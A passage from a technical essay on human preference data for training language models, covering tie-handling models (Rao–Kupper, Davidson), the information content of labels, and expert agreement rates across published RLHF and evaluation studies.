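If the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, the conversion from vote shares to reward differences fails, and so do the predictions it gives for pairs that nobody compared. The vote shares, the agreement rate and the bounds derived from that rate remain valid.

The choice of curve matters little for moderate shares. Under both the logistic curve and Thurstone's normal curve, the difference behind an 80 percent share is 1.6 times the difference behind a 70 percent share. For a 99 percent share, the factor is 5.4 under the logistic curve but 4.4 under the normal one. Estimates of large differences therefore depend heavily on the assumed curve, which is hard to choose from the data because labels favoring the weaker item are rare on such pairs.

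Careless errors cause a larger distortion. If annotators accidentally pick the wrong output 5 percent of the time, the better output gets only 95 percent of the labels, even in the clearest pair. The Bradley–Terry model converts that share to a reward difference of 2.9, however large the real difference is.

The noise may also vary between items. *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, another Thurstone article, describes three specimens, A, B and C, for which judges' impressions vary by different amounts. Judges prefer B to A 71 percent of the time and C to B 71 percent of the time, yet one gap in quality is one and a half times the other. The Bradley–Terry model would give both pairs the same reward difference. The same error could occur with language models if annotators judge short answers consistently and long ones erratically.

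Dumoulin and colleagues regard the right choice model as an empirical question, and find that wrong assumptions about annotators can produce badly adapted models. Bradley's test checks the Bradley–Terry model directly by comparing the vote shares it predicts with the observed ones. In his experience with food and consumer products, the model usually fitted well, and when it didn't, one or more items often had a characteristic that the others lacked. But the test requires many votes on the same pairs, and a developer who relies on pooling may have collected only one vote per pair.

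## Ties and forced choices

The Bradley–Terry model assigns zero probability to a tie, even when two goldfish poems are equally good. Some interfaces offer a tie as a third answer.

A label that can be a win, a loss or a tie carries at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. It reaches that limit only if the three outcomes are equally common and annotators are perfectly consistent. In practice, ties make up less than a third of labels. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) analyses votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two chatbots. Among pairs of chatbots with at least 200 decided votes, the median tie rate was 11.4 percent, rising to 21.1 percent for closely matched pairs.

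If 11.4 percent of labels are ties and the rest split evenly, a label has an entropy of 1.40 bits, up from one bit without ties. But the response noise also rises, because annotators can disagree about whether to call a tie as well as about which output is better. The net gain in information depends on how quickly ties decrease as the reward difference grows.

### The Rao–Kupper and Davidson models

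Two extensions of the Bradley–Terry model allow for ties, and Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) explain the reasoning behind each in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*. Rao and Kupper (1967) supposed that a judge may be unable to detect a small difference. The judge forms an impression of each item, as in the Bradley–Terry model, but names a winner only if the impressions differ by more than a threshold, η, and otherwise declares a tie.

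The gap between the two impressions follows a logistic distribution centred on d, so the first output wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(η − d)). With ν = e^η, and π₁ and π₂ for the strengths of the two outputs as before, the probabilities are:

P(first wins) = π₁/(π₁ + νπ₂)

P(second wins) = π₂/(π₂ + νπ₁)

P(tie) = (ν² − 1)π₁π₂ / ((π₁ + νπ₂)(π₂ + νπ₁))

Setting ν = 1 removes the threshold and gives the Bradley–Terry model. Two equally good outputs tie with probability (ν − 1)/(ν + 1).

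Davidson (1970) started from Luce's choice axiom, which implies that offering a tie should leave the odds of a win against a loss at π₁/π₂. Davidson also wanted the probability of a tie to be proportional to the geometric mean of the two strengths, which is the square root of their product. Together these requirements give:

P(first wins) = π₁/(π₁ + π₂ + δ√(π₁π₂))

P(tie) = δ√(π₁π₂)/(π₁ + π₂ + δ√(π₁π₂))

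δ sets how common ties are. In *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019) point out that the geometric mean has the same units as the strengths, so δ has a direct interpretation: two equally good items tie with probability δ/(2 + δ). If the ties are removed, the remaining choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

Davidson's model therefore satisfies Luce's axiom, unlike the Rao–Kupper model. For the three poems in the earlier example, the odds of a win against a loss under Davidson's model stay at 2 to 1, 3 to 1 and 6 to 1, whatever the value of δ. Under the Rao–Kupper model with ν = 2 and the same strengths, the odds are 2.5 to 1, 4.2 to 1 and 9.75 to 1. The product of the first two is 10.5 rather than 9.75, so the odds no longer multiply along the chain.

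The two models also differ on pairs where one output is clearly better. With ν = 2 and δ = 1, both predict that equally good outputs tie a third of the time. At a reward difference of 4, however, Davidson's model predicts ties 12 percent of the time and the Rao–Kupper model 3 percent. A threshold more naturally describes someone who fails to notice a difference, but that doesn't show that the Rao–Kupper model predicts annotators' ties better.

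### How much the third answer adds

Suppose that annotators follow the Rao–Kupper model with ν = 2, and that the reward difference d is equally likely to be −2, 0 or 2. The outcomes are then:

| Reward difference | First wins | Tie | Second wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79 percent | 15 percent | 6 percent |
| 0 | 33 percent | 33 percent | 33 percent |
| −2 | 6 percent | 15 percent | 79 percent |

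Averaged over the three cases, each side wins 39 percent of the time and 21 percent of labels are ties, so the label has 1.53 bits of entropy. If the developer already knew the reward difference d, the label would still have 1.15 bits of entropy on average. The three-way label therefore carries 0.38 bits about d.

Now suppose the interface forbids ties, and annotators who would have called a tie flip a coin. The better output then wins 86 percent of the time when d is 2 or −2, and each output wins half the time when d is 0. The label has an entropy of one bit, of which 0.72 bits are noise, leaving 0.28 bits of information. Allowing ties raises the entropy by 0.53 bits but the information by only 0.10 bits.

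Most of that 0.10-bit gain comes from keeping coin flips out of the wins and losses. If the developer allowed ties but discarded them, the wins and losses would still supply 0.35 bits per pair shown. The ties add only 0.03 bits. A tie is fairly weak evidence that d is 0, raising the probability of that case from 33 to 53 percent.

Assuming a coin flip may be too pessimistic. In the threshold model, an annotator who would call a tie still has a slightly stronger impression of one output, and could follow it if forced to choose. That impression favours the better output 63 percent of the time when d is 2 or −2. The forced choice then follows the ordinary Bradley–Terry model and carries 0.32 bits, which is still less than the developer would get by allowing ties and discarding them.

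These figures depend on the assumed model. Under Davidson's model with δ = 1 and the same three reward differences, the three-way label carries 0.24 bits and the forced choice, with ties broken by coin flip, carries 0.17 bits.

### Forcing, dropping and halving

How a developer handles ties also changes the reward differences that the Bradley–Terry model recovers. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, analyse the forced choice. They assume that annotators follow the Rao–Kupper model and label at random when they see a tie. Each output then receives its own wins plus half the ties, and a reward model fitted to those labels learns a difference of

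d + ln((2ν + (1 + ν²)e^(−d)) / (1 + ν² + 2νe^(−d))).

The second term always has the opposite sign to d, so the learned difference is too small. The error never exceeds ln((1 + ν²)/(2ν)), which is 0.22 when ν is 2 and 0.96 when ν is 5. The relative error is largest for close pairs. For very small differences, the learned value is 4ν/(1 + ν)² times the true one, or 89 percent of it when ν is 2 and 56 percent when ν is 5.

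Counting a tie as half a win for each side gives the same average as a coin flip, so it shrinks the reward difference by the same amount. Dropping ties works in the other direction under the Rao–Kupper model, because it removes votes that would have pulled the result towards an even split. Under Davidson's model, dropping ties causes no distortion. For a pair whose true reward difference is 2, a Bradley–Terry fit to a large number of votes would give:

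| Treatment of ties | If annotators follow Rao–Kupper (ν = 2) | If annotators follow Davidson (δ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 2.52 | 2.00 |
| Half a win each, or a coin flip | 1.83 | 1.31 |

Counting a tie as half a win for each chatbot adds no random noise, whereas settling it with a coin flip does. Suppose a fifth of votes are ties and one chatbot wins 60 percent of the rest. A developer needs about 120 votes for that chatbot's lead to be twice the standard error, whether they drop the ties or count them as half wins. If they settle ties with coin flips, they need about 150.

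*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* also compares dropping ties with halving them on the Chatbot Arena votes. It finds that including ties reduces the smallest measured leads, and so describes estimates made without ties as optimistic. In the 120-vote example, halving narrows the lead from 10 percentage points to 8 but reduces the sampling error by about the same proportion. Dropping ties is misleading mainly when a developer counts only the 96 decided votes as annotation work and forgets the 24 ties that annotators also had to judge. Published agreement rates can also change depending on how ties are treated.

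Counting a tie as half a win can also preserve the ranking even when it distorts the gaps between items. Firth and colleagues note that if every item is compared with every other equally often, Davidson's model ranks them exactly as a league table would, with two points for a win and one for a tie.

### Experiments on training with ties

Developers commonly discard close pairs before training. Chen and colleagues cite Llama 3, whose developers kept pairs in which one response was better or significantly better and dropped pairs with similar responses. To test what is lost by dropping close pairs, they trained language models with DPO and with two variants that replace the Bradley–Terry model with the Rao–Kupper or the Davidson model. For a tied pair, the variants push the reward difference towards zero.

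Automatic scores, rather than human labels, determined the ties in these experiments. For translation, a model produced 32 versions of each sentence, and BLEURT, an automatic quality metric, scored them against a reference translation. The best and worst versions formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind for Chinese to English and about 800 of each for French to English. For summaries, a model was trained with DPO on all of the existing preference data, and the pair with the smallest reward difference for each prompt counted as the tie.

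Adding the tied pairs to the training data for ordinary DPO, which treats one output in each pair as the winner, made translations and summaries worse. The two variants avoided this loss, performing about as well as DPO trained on clear pairs alone while staying closer to the model they started from.

More direct evidence about the information in ties comes from translation pairs held out from training. In one setting, a model trained with DPO on clear pairs alone recognised 87 percent of clear pairs but only 33 percent of ties. The Rao–Kupper variant, trained on both, recognised 75 percent of clear pairs and 72 percent of ties. The first model, which had seen no examples of outputs that should score about the same, also tended to give one output of a tied pair nearly all the preference probability. But half of the translation pairs were constructed ties, a far larger share than in the Chatbot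 Arena votes, so the benefit of training on ties could be smaller on ordinary preference data.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they also lacked ties labelled by people. They used two language models, Llama3-70b and Qwen2-72b, to label ties in an existing collection of more than 160,000 human preferences. Llama labelled 847 pairs as ties (about 0.5 percent), and Qwen labelled 3,553 (about 2 percent). The researchers then trained a smaller model with DPO and with a Rao–Kupper version of it on subsets that contained different shares of ties. As the judge, they used whichever language model had not labelled the ties.

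The Rao–Kupper version of DPO beat ordinary DPO more often as the share of ties rose, and clearly more than half the time when every training pair was a tie. That last result is weak evidence that models learn much from ties, because the advantage could come largely from avoiding bad training. When all pairs are ties, ordinary DPO is trained to prefer one of two supposedly equal outputs, while the Rao–Kupper version learns mainly to give them similar scores.

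In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues corrected for the shrinkage in the original human preferences, without adding ties. With ν set to 5, a small model's accuracy at predicting held-out preferences rose from 53 to 60 percent. A larger model trained with the correction beat ordinary DPO in 56 percent of decided comparisons with Llama as the judge and 54 percent with Qwen. The threshold is an assumption, because the data contain no ties from which to estimate it.

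*RENEW* (2026) found no consistent difference between dropping ties and labeling them 0.5 when using preferences to train models that predict what happens next in mazes and puzzles. A program supplied the preferences and declared a tie only when two predictions had exactly the same error. Human annotators may also declare a tie because they missed a difference, and this result is weak evidence about how to handle those ties.

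A tie carries more information when the reward model predicts a clear winner. If longer answers usually win in a collection of preferences, a reward model may learn to reward length itself. A tie between a long answer and an equally good short one is evidence against doing so. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) adds constructed ties, in which the two responses are equally useful but differ in some irrelevant feature. It selects the ties for which a model trained on the original preferences predicts the largest reward difference. Under its assumptions about how the ties are distributed, this choice gives the largest expected initial reduction in reliance on irrelevant features.

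### How well the formulas fit

Wainer (2022), in *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms*, compared Davidson's model with three simple rules: drop ties, count them as half a win for each side, or count them as a full win for both. The data came from comparing the accuracy of classification programs, not from human judgments. The more accurate program won on each dataset, unless the difference was small relative to the variation between test runs, in which case the two tied.

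Davidson's model fitted much worse than the simple rules, which all performed about as well as one another. In the largest comparison, with 16 programs and 132 datasets, the model's 90 percent prediction intervals contained 38 percent of the observed counts, while those for the simple rules contained 85 to 95 percent. On a standard measure of predictive fit, where lower is better, the model scored 4,730 and the simple rules scored 760 to 824.

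Wainer calls the result unexpected, and there are reasons to give it little weight. Each rule changes the counts that the model has to predict, so the scores aren't directly comparable. The simple rules turn ties into wins or remove them, so their models never have to predict a tie. Wainer also presents Davidson's formula for the overall probability of a win as the probability of a win given that there was no tie. If the program used it that way, the poor fit could partly be due to an implementation error.

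Human votes provide a better test. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) fitted the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models to Chatbot Arena votes. With a single tie parameter for all pairs of chatbots, the models' errors on ties exceeded 10 percent. Letting the parameter vary between pairs, with each pair's value built from contributions by its two chatbots, cut those errors by two orders of magnitude and also improved the fit to wins and losses.

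A model with more parameters usually fits the same data better, but this improvement is large enough to suggest that the reward difference alone doesn't determine how often people call a tie. Some pairs of chatbots tie more often than others for reasons a single threshold can't capture.

### Equally good, equally bad and cannot tell

Annotators may give the same tie label to different judgments. An annotator comparing two poems might choose it because both seem excellent, because both seem terrible, or because they can't tell which is better.

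"Equally good" and "equally bad" both imply a reward difference d near zero, so merging them loses no information about d, but it does lose information about the overall quality of the outputs. In the worked example, 21 percent of labels were ties. If half of those meant "both good" and half meant "both bad", separate buttons could add up to 0.21 bits per pair about overall quality, twice what allowing ties added about d. However, the Bradley–Terry model can't use this information, because adding the same amount to both scores leaves every prediction unchanged.

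The wording of the question also matters. When Liu and colleagues asked language models to judge finished outputs, they offered "Both" and "Neither" as separate answers and counted only clear wins and losses in the win rates. To find ties for training, they asked only whether two responses were "equally good". A model could reasonably answer "no" for two equally useless responses, and the pair would then stay in the data as a preference.

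"Cannot tell" describes the annotator. If someone can't follow either of two proofs, their answer isn't evidence that the proofs are equally sound. Suppose that in the worked example a fifth of annotators press the tie button for this reason, regardless of the reward difference d. A tie then raises the probability that d is 0 from 33 percent to only 42 percent. A developer who treated every tie as a judgment that the two responses are equally good would estimate 53 percent.

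An annotator may also understand both outputs and still be unable to rank them, perhaps because one poem is funnier and the other more moving. A slight improvement to one poem should make it the winner if the two are exactly equal, but may not if they are hard to compare. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), which tests language models on problems involving preferences, treats tied and incomparable items as separate cases.

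A statistical model can allow for unnoticed differences, but it needs data that help to separate them from small ones. In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026) ask a language model to name the features on which two texts differ. Leaving a feature out counts as evidence that the texts are similar on it, but the statistical model also estimates how readily the language model mentions each feature and treats the omission of a rarely mentioned one as weaker evidence. A single tie button doesn't record which features seemed similar, so a developer who wants to know why annotators couldn't choose has to offer a separate answer for each reason.

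## How often experts agree, and how many bits that leaves

Researchers have reported agreement rates on pairwise comparisons from about 54 to about 90 percent, which would convert to anything from less than 0.1 to 0.8 bits per label. But much of the spread comes from how each study counted ties and which outputs it compared, so the reported rates shouldn't be converted directly.

### Domain experts in 2025 and 2026

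*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared work by AI models with work by experienced professionals. OpenAI recruited people from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years of experience, to write tasks based on their own jobs. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and the product the professional made, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. Each task takes a professional seven hours on average.

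For 220 of the tasks, OpenAI hired more experts from the relevant occupations to grade the work. They ranked the human and model versions without being told which was which, taking over an hour per comparison on average. Agreement between two graders was scored as 1 if they gave the same answer, 0.5 if only one of them called a tie, and 0 if they picked opposite winners. Average agreement was 70.8 percent.

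Removing the labels didn't fully hide the source of each output. Patwardhan and colleagues note that Grok, a chatbot from xAI, occasionally referred to itself by name, and that OpenAI's models often used em dashes. Graders who recognise a model's style may share a view of that model, which would raise their agreement without giving a developer much information about the particular pair.

Experts agreed less often about long research reports. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which five experts, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree, judged six AI systems' reports on computer science questions. The experts read three reports at a time, which took 45 to 50 minutes, and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. The researchers converted the medals into 600 pairwise comparisons, each judged by two experts.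 The two experts gave the same answer (first better, second better or tie) 55.0 percent of the time.

*Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 6,000 comparisons of AI-written research proposals from 105 computer science researchers. The researchers could pick either proposal, call a tie or reject both as bad. They judged overall quality by which idea they would rather invest time and resources in. Where at least two researchers had judged the same pair, they agreed 56.8 percent of the time on overall quality, 54.4 percent on novelty and 53.8 percent on feasibility, with a tie counting as half a vote for each side. In small pilots with four biologists and four physicists, agreement on overall quality was about 54 percent.

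However, the 56.8 percent agreement is hard to reconcile with other results from Ideation Arena. Two researchers answering at random, choosing each answer as often as the panel did, would agree 50.6 percent of the time. Chance-corrected agreement is therefore only about 0.13, yet Chen and colleagues report 0.61 on Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance.

Automated judges also seem to score too high for an agreement rate of 56.8 percent. At that rate, a judge that always picked the panel's favourite would match at most about 68 percent of the votes, not counting any credit for predicting ties. Yet the best of the 14 language models that Chen and colleagues tested as judges scored 72.6 percent. Perhaps the pairs with more than one vote were closer than the rest, or the published agreement rate is too low. Either way, that rate deserves less weight than GDPval's.

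### Earlier rates

The older studies mostly used contractors, students or the researchers themselves. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) found that OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other on 73 percent of comparisons between summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported that the contractors who labelled training data for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time, and a separate group of contractors about 77 percent. *Training a helpful and harmless assistant with reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reported about 63 percent agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers.

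For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wrote 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and had six chatbots answer them. They counted their 58 judges, mostly graduate students, as experts. With ties counted as a third verdict, two judges agreed 63 percent of the time on answers to the first question and 67 percent on answers to the follow-up. Without ties, the rates were 81 and 82 percent.

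Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, had two Berkeley graduate students recheck a sample of votes from the public website of that name. The students looked up facts with a search engine and usually spent three to five minutes on each pair of answers. They agreed with each other 89.8 percent of the time when GPT-4-Turbo faced the much weaker Llama-2-13B, and 79.4 percent when it faced GPT-3.5-Turbo.

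The table gives bits of information about the choice probability for the rates that can be converted. Four studies report their rates without a tie rule, so for those the calculation assumes that every label named a winner.

| Study | Who judged | What they compared | Tie rule | Agreement | Bits per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues, 2025 | Professionals in the relevant occupation | Work products by people and models | Half credit if one grader calls a tie | 70.8% | at most 0.42 |
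| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | Computer science researchers | Research proposals | Half votes | 56.8% | at most 0.14 |
| Hwang and colleagues, 2026 | Five experts, mostly computer scientists | Long research reports | Exact match on three answers | 55.0% | not converted |
| Chiang and colleagues, 2024 | Two graduate students | GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-13B | Not given | 89.8% | 0.70 to 0.80 |
| Chiang and colleagues, 2024 | Two graduate students | GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo | Not given | 79.4% | 0.48 to 0.59 |
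| Zheng and colleagues, 2023 | Mostly graduate students | First answers by six chatbots | Exact match on three answers | 63% | not converted |
| Zheng and colleagues, 2023 | Mostly graduate students | First answers by six chatbots | Ties dropped | 81% | 0.51 to 0.62 |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Contractors who labelled training data | Chatbot answers | Not given | 73% | 0.36 to 0.46 |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Other contractors | Chatbot answers | Not given | 77% | 0.44 to 0.54 |
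| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | Researchers against crowd workers | Chatbot answers | Not given | 63% | 0.20 to 0.26 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Researchers | Summaries | Not given | 73% | 0.36 to 0.46 |

The table's two 63 percent rates mean different things. In Bai and colleagues' study, guessing would give 50 percent agreement if every label named a winner, so 63 percent is a modest improvement. Zheng and colleagues' calculation assumes three equally likely answers, so guessing would give only 33 percent. Putting their 63 percent into the two-way formula would count every case where only one judge called a tie as a full disagreement.

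### What the tie rule does to the rate

The tie rule matters in the MT-Bench votes on first answers, where Zheng and colleagues report that two human judges agreed in 63 percent of all 721 comparisons but in 81 percent of the 479 where neither called a tie. In those 479, the judges therefore picked the same winner about 388 times and opposite winners about 91 times. Across all 721, they matched about 454 times, so both must have called a tie in the other 66 matches. In the remaining 176 comparisons, one judge called a tie and the other picked a winner.

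From these counts we can work out what other tie rules would have given on the same votes. The guessing column is for hypothetical judges who answer at random but call ties 21 percent of the time, as the real judges did.

| Tie rule | Agreement | Agreement from guessing | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match on three answers | 63% | 35% | 0.43 |
| A coin flip settles each tie | 71% | 50% | 0.41 |
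| Half credit if only one judge calls a tie | 75% | 52% | 0.48 |
| Ties dropped | 81% | 50% | 0.62 |

The same judgments therefore give between 63 and 81 percent agreement, depending on how ties are counted. After correcting for chance, the three rules that keep ties give similar figures, but dropping ties still gives a much higher one. Dropping ties removes a third of the comparisons, mostly ones where at least one judge saw little difference, so the same judges are scored only on the clearer pairs.

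How ties are counted also changes the number of bits. The 81 percent rate gives 0.51 to 0.62 bits per label, but only for pairs where both judges named a winner. If the interface had forbidden ties and undecided judges had flipped a coin, the 71 percent rate would give 0.32 to 0.41 bits for every pair shown. A developer who plans a labelling budget from the 81 percent rate would overestimate the bits per comparison by about half.

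GDPval's half-credit rule also slightly overstates agreement. When both graders call a tie, the rule counts full agreement, but if each grader broke the tie with a coin flip, they would match only half the time. The two-way rate is therefore lower than 70.8 percent by half the share of comparisons in which both graders called a tie, so the main table gives only an upper bound for GDPval. If both graders called a tie about 9 percent of the time, as in MT-Bench, the two-way rate would be 66 percent, or 0.25 to 0.32 bits.

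The expected score from guessing under half credit depends on how often people use the tie button. It is 50 percent if they never do and 56 percent if all three answers are equally common. In Ideation Arena, where about 11 percent of judgments of overall quality were ties, it was close to 50 percent.

The studies' agreement rates are closer when scored under the same rule. With half credit, GDPval's graders agreed on 71 percent of comparisons, and MT-Bench's judges would have agreed on 75 percent. On exact matches, agreement was 63 percent for MT-Bench and 55 percent for the research reports, a gap of 8 points rather than the 26 suggested by the headline figures of 81 and 55 percent.

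Hwang and colleagues also give a half-credit figure for their reports, 82.9 percent, but it can't be right. If 55.0 percent of comparisons match exactly, the other 45.0 percent can earn at most half a point each, so the rate can't exceed 77.5 percent. The calculation may have given full credit whenever one expert called a tie, though this is only a guess. If so, the half-credit rate would be about 69 percent, close to GDPval's.

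### How far apart the outputs are

Agreement also depends on which outputs the researchers compare. Two lawyers may disagree about which of two competent contracts is better, but agree immediately if one contract is missing half its clauses. Patwardhan and colleagues found the highest agreement for the weakest models, whose work was easier to distinguish from a professional's and less likely to be preferred.

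Hwang and colleagues tested this by recalculating agreement for subsets of their six systems, with the same experts and the same tie rule:

| Systems compared | Exact agreement |
|---|---|
| The best and the worst | 73.1% |
| One strong, one middling and one weak | 64.1% |
| All six | 55.0% |
| The best three | 57.0% |
| The best two | 55.3% |

The difference between the top and bottom rows is as large as the difference between many published studies. It is also uncertain, because 600 comparisons spread evenly give only 40 for each pair of systems, and each pair's rate then has a standard error of seven or eight percentage points. But MT-Bench found a similar pattern with an automated judge. With ties removed, agreement between GPT-4 and the human judges rose from 70 percent for evenly matched chatbots to nearly 100 percent for the most unequal ones.

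When two systems are unequal, high agreement between experts can be weak evidence about individual outputs. In comparisons of GPT-4-Turbo with Llama-2-13B, Chiang and colleagues' two experts preferred GPT-4-Turbo 89.4 and 86.9 percent of the time. If they had voted at those rates without reading anything, and there were no ties, they would still have agreed 0.894 × 0.869 + 0.106 × 0.131 = 79 percent of the time. They actually agreed 89.8 percent of the time, which is only about halfway from 79 percent to perfect agreement.

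Agreement exceeds chance by even less in the comparison with GPT-3.5-Turbo. The experts preferred GPT-4-Turbo 82.5 and 89.4 percent of the time, so they would agree 76 percent of the time if their votes were unrelated. They actually agreed 79.4 percent of the time, which is only a few points higher.

A label adds fewer bits if the developer knows which model wrote which answer. A developer who expects GPT-4-Turbo to beat Llama-2-13B 88 percent of the time already has 1 − H(0.88), or about 0.47 bits, of the information in the label. Subtracting this from the range in the main table leaves 0.22 to 0.32 bits. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the same calculation leaves 0.07 to 0.17 bits. A label from the pair of experts who agree 89.8 percent of the time could therefore add less information than a label from contractors who agree 73 percent of the time, if the contractors compare outputs that the developer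 can't rank in advance.

The two outputs in a training pair often come from the same language model. Knowing the source then gives no hint about the winner, and the outputs usually don't differ enough in quality to raise agreement. Agreement rates from comparisons of strong and weak chatbots are therefore a poor guide to such pairs. The subset of Hwang and colleagues' study that covers the two best systems is closer to this case, although those are still two different systems.

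Published agreement rates are hard to compare without knowing how unequal the systems were and how ties were counted. Hwang and colleagues list three benchmarks for research answers whose expert judges agreed 68, 68.4 and 84 percent of the time. *OpenScholar* (2024), at 68 percent, and *ResearchQA* (2025), at 84 percent, each compared three systems, so the number of systems can't explain the gap between them. One set of systems may have been more unequal, the studies may have counted ties differently, or the judges may really have agreed more in *ResearchQA*.

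### Experts and non-experts on the same pairs

Experts seem likely to agree with each other more often than non-experts do, since they know what to look for. Comparing a study of experts with a study of crowd workers can't test this, because the studies also differ in the outputs judged and the rules for ties. The best test would have two experts and two non-experts judge each pair, but the studies in the table at best approximate this design.

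The Chatbot Arena recheck has two experts and one website visitor for each pair:

| GPT-4-Turbo's opponent | Two experts | Visitor and expert 1 | Visitor and expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 89.8% | 72.8% | 77.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 79.4% | 73.8% | 83.1% |

In comparisons against Llama-2-13B, the two experts agreed with each other much more than either agreed with the visitors. But the visitors agreed with one of the experts more often than the experts agreed with each other when the comparison was against GPT-3.5-Turbo. Chiang and colleagues attribute the gap between visitors and experts mostly to visitors making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. That is plausible because the experts had instructions to check facts, but those instructions mean the experts differed from the visitors in time and effort as well as in knowledge.

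A visitor to Chatbot Arena writes the question and knows what they wanted from the answer, while an expert has to infer it. Some of the disagreement between visitors and experts may therefore come from experts misjudging what the visitor wanted. Because only one visitor judged each pair, we can't tell from the data how often two visitors would have agreed.

The study by Stiennon and colleagues shows no advantage for researchers. Contractors agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time. The difference is within the margin of error, so it doesn't show that contractors were better either. The researchers had trained the contractors and given them feedback, which could have taught the contractors to apply the same standards.

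Hwang and colleagues studied depth of expertise by having experts judge reports on questions near their field and then on questions they had written themselves about topics they knew intimately. An automated judge agreed with the experts' overall preferences on 65.0 percent of the pairs near their field and 57.3 percent of the pairs on their own questions. Hwang and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge resembles a general researcher more than a specialist. But there were only 60 and 75 pairs, respectively, and the difference is smaller than its standard error of about eight points. The comparison also doesn't directly measure whether two specialists would agree with each other.

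There is no good evidence that expertise raises agreement in general. It probably does when one output contains an error that a non-expert would miss. When both outputs are sound and the choice depends on priorities, specialists may have more reasons to disagree. A developer who pays for experts may still get more accurate labels when there is a correct answer, since annotators can agree with each other and still be wrong.

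### How far "60 to 80 percent" holds

Most published rates of pairwise agreement fall roughly between 60 and 80 percent. That range includes GDPval's professionals, the InstructGPT contractors, the OpenAI researchers who compared summaries, and Anthropic's crowd workers. It also includes the MT-Bench judges if ties are broken at random.

Most of the highest agreement rates have little to do with how reliable the judges were. MT-Bench's 81 and 82 percent come from dropping ties. The 89.8 percent in the Chatbot Arena recheck comes from a contest that one side nearly always won. *ResearchQA*'s 84 percent may be a real exception, but the figure alone isn't enough to tell.

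The low exceptions are more of a concern. The 55 percent for research reports is an exact-match rate, and the two-way equivalent would be higher, possibly well within the range. The 57 percent for research proposals already gives half credit for ties, so the tie rule can't explain why it is low. If that figure is right, a label on two research proposals carries at most 0.14 bits about the panel's preferences. The figure is doubtful enough that it would be rash to rely on it, but it comes from the only study here in which experts judged untested ideas. Agreement could well be lower for that kind of work than for spreadsheets or summaries.

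Even where the range holds, it converts to a wide range of bits per label. Two developers who both say their experts agree "60 to 80 percent" of the time could have labels that differ threefold in information. The agreement rates closest to ordinary training data, from Bai and colleagues and from Ouyang and colleagues, run from 63 to 77 percent. If those labels had no ties, they carried 0.20 to 0.54 bits each.

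A developer can get a better estimate by measuring agreement on the outputs it plans to use than by borrowing one of these rates, which were measured on different outputs under different tie rules. If two experts each label the same 400 pairs of those outputs, an agreement rate near 70 percent will have a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, and the upper bound on the bits per label will have a margin of about 0.09. This requires 400 extra labels.

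## When disagreement is not random error

Converting an agreement rate into bits about the correct answer assumes that each pair has a correct answer and that annotators make errors independently. At least one of these assumptions fails if annotators share a bias, want different things, or have no settled view of the pair and make up an answer.

### Shared bias

Suppose that one answer in each pair is better, and that the longer answer is better half the time. On half of the pairs, annotators can see which answer is better, and each picks it with probability 0.9. On the rest, they can't, and each picks the longer answer with probability 0.9.

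Two annotators then agree on 82 percent of pairs, which the formula converts to a label accuracy of 0.90 and 0.53 bits per label. But their labels are right 90 percent of the time on half of the pairs and 50 percent of the time on the other half, so the real accuracy is 0.70 and a label carries only 0.12 bits about which answer is better. The 0.53 bits measure how much information a label carries about which answer the pool prefers, which is the longer one in three pairs out of four. A label also carries more information about another annotator's vote (0.32 bits) than about the correct answer, which can't happen when errors are independent.

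Extra votes help very little. Even with unlimited votes, the majority would be right on only 75 percent of pairs: all of those where annotators could see the quality and half of the others. If a developer takes length into account, each label carries slightly more information, 0.15 bits in total, because a vote for the shorter answer is right 83 percent of the time and a vote for the longer one only 64 percent. The same arithmetic applies to a confident tone, or to anything else that annotators like regardless of quality.

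A reward model can favour long answers even if its annotators didn't. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on Anthropic's preference data after randomly swapping some of the labels. With half of them swapped, the labels carried no information, but the models' scores still had a correlation of 0.39 with length, compared with 0.16 with the original labels. Testing the annotators directly requires pairs where the better answer is known and is sometimes the shorter one.

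### Different priorities

Annotators can also disagree without anyone being wrong. Suppose 30 percent of annotators care a lot about humour and prefer the looser goldfish poem by a reward difference of 4, while the other 70 percent prefer the couplets by 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the looser poem gets 98 percent of the votes in the humour group and 27 percent in the other group, or 48 percent overall.

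The next label carries 0.37 bits of information about which group the annotator belongs to, and so about how that person will judge other poems, even though it looks like response noise to a developer who already knows that the pool splits 48 to 52. A developer who doesn't record who gave each label loses this information.

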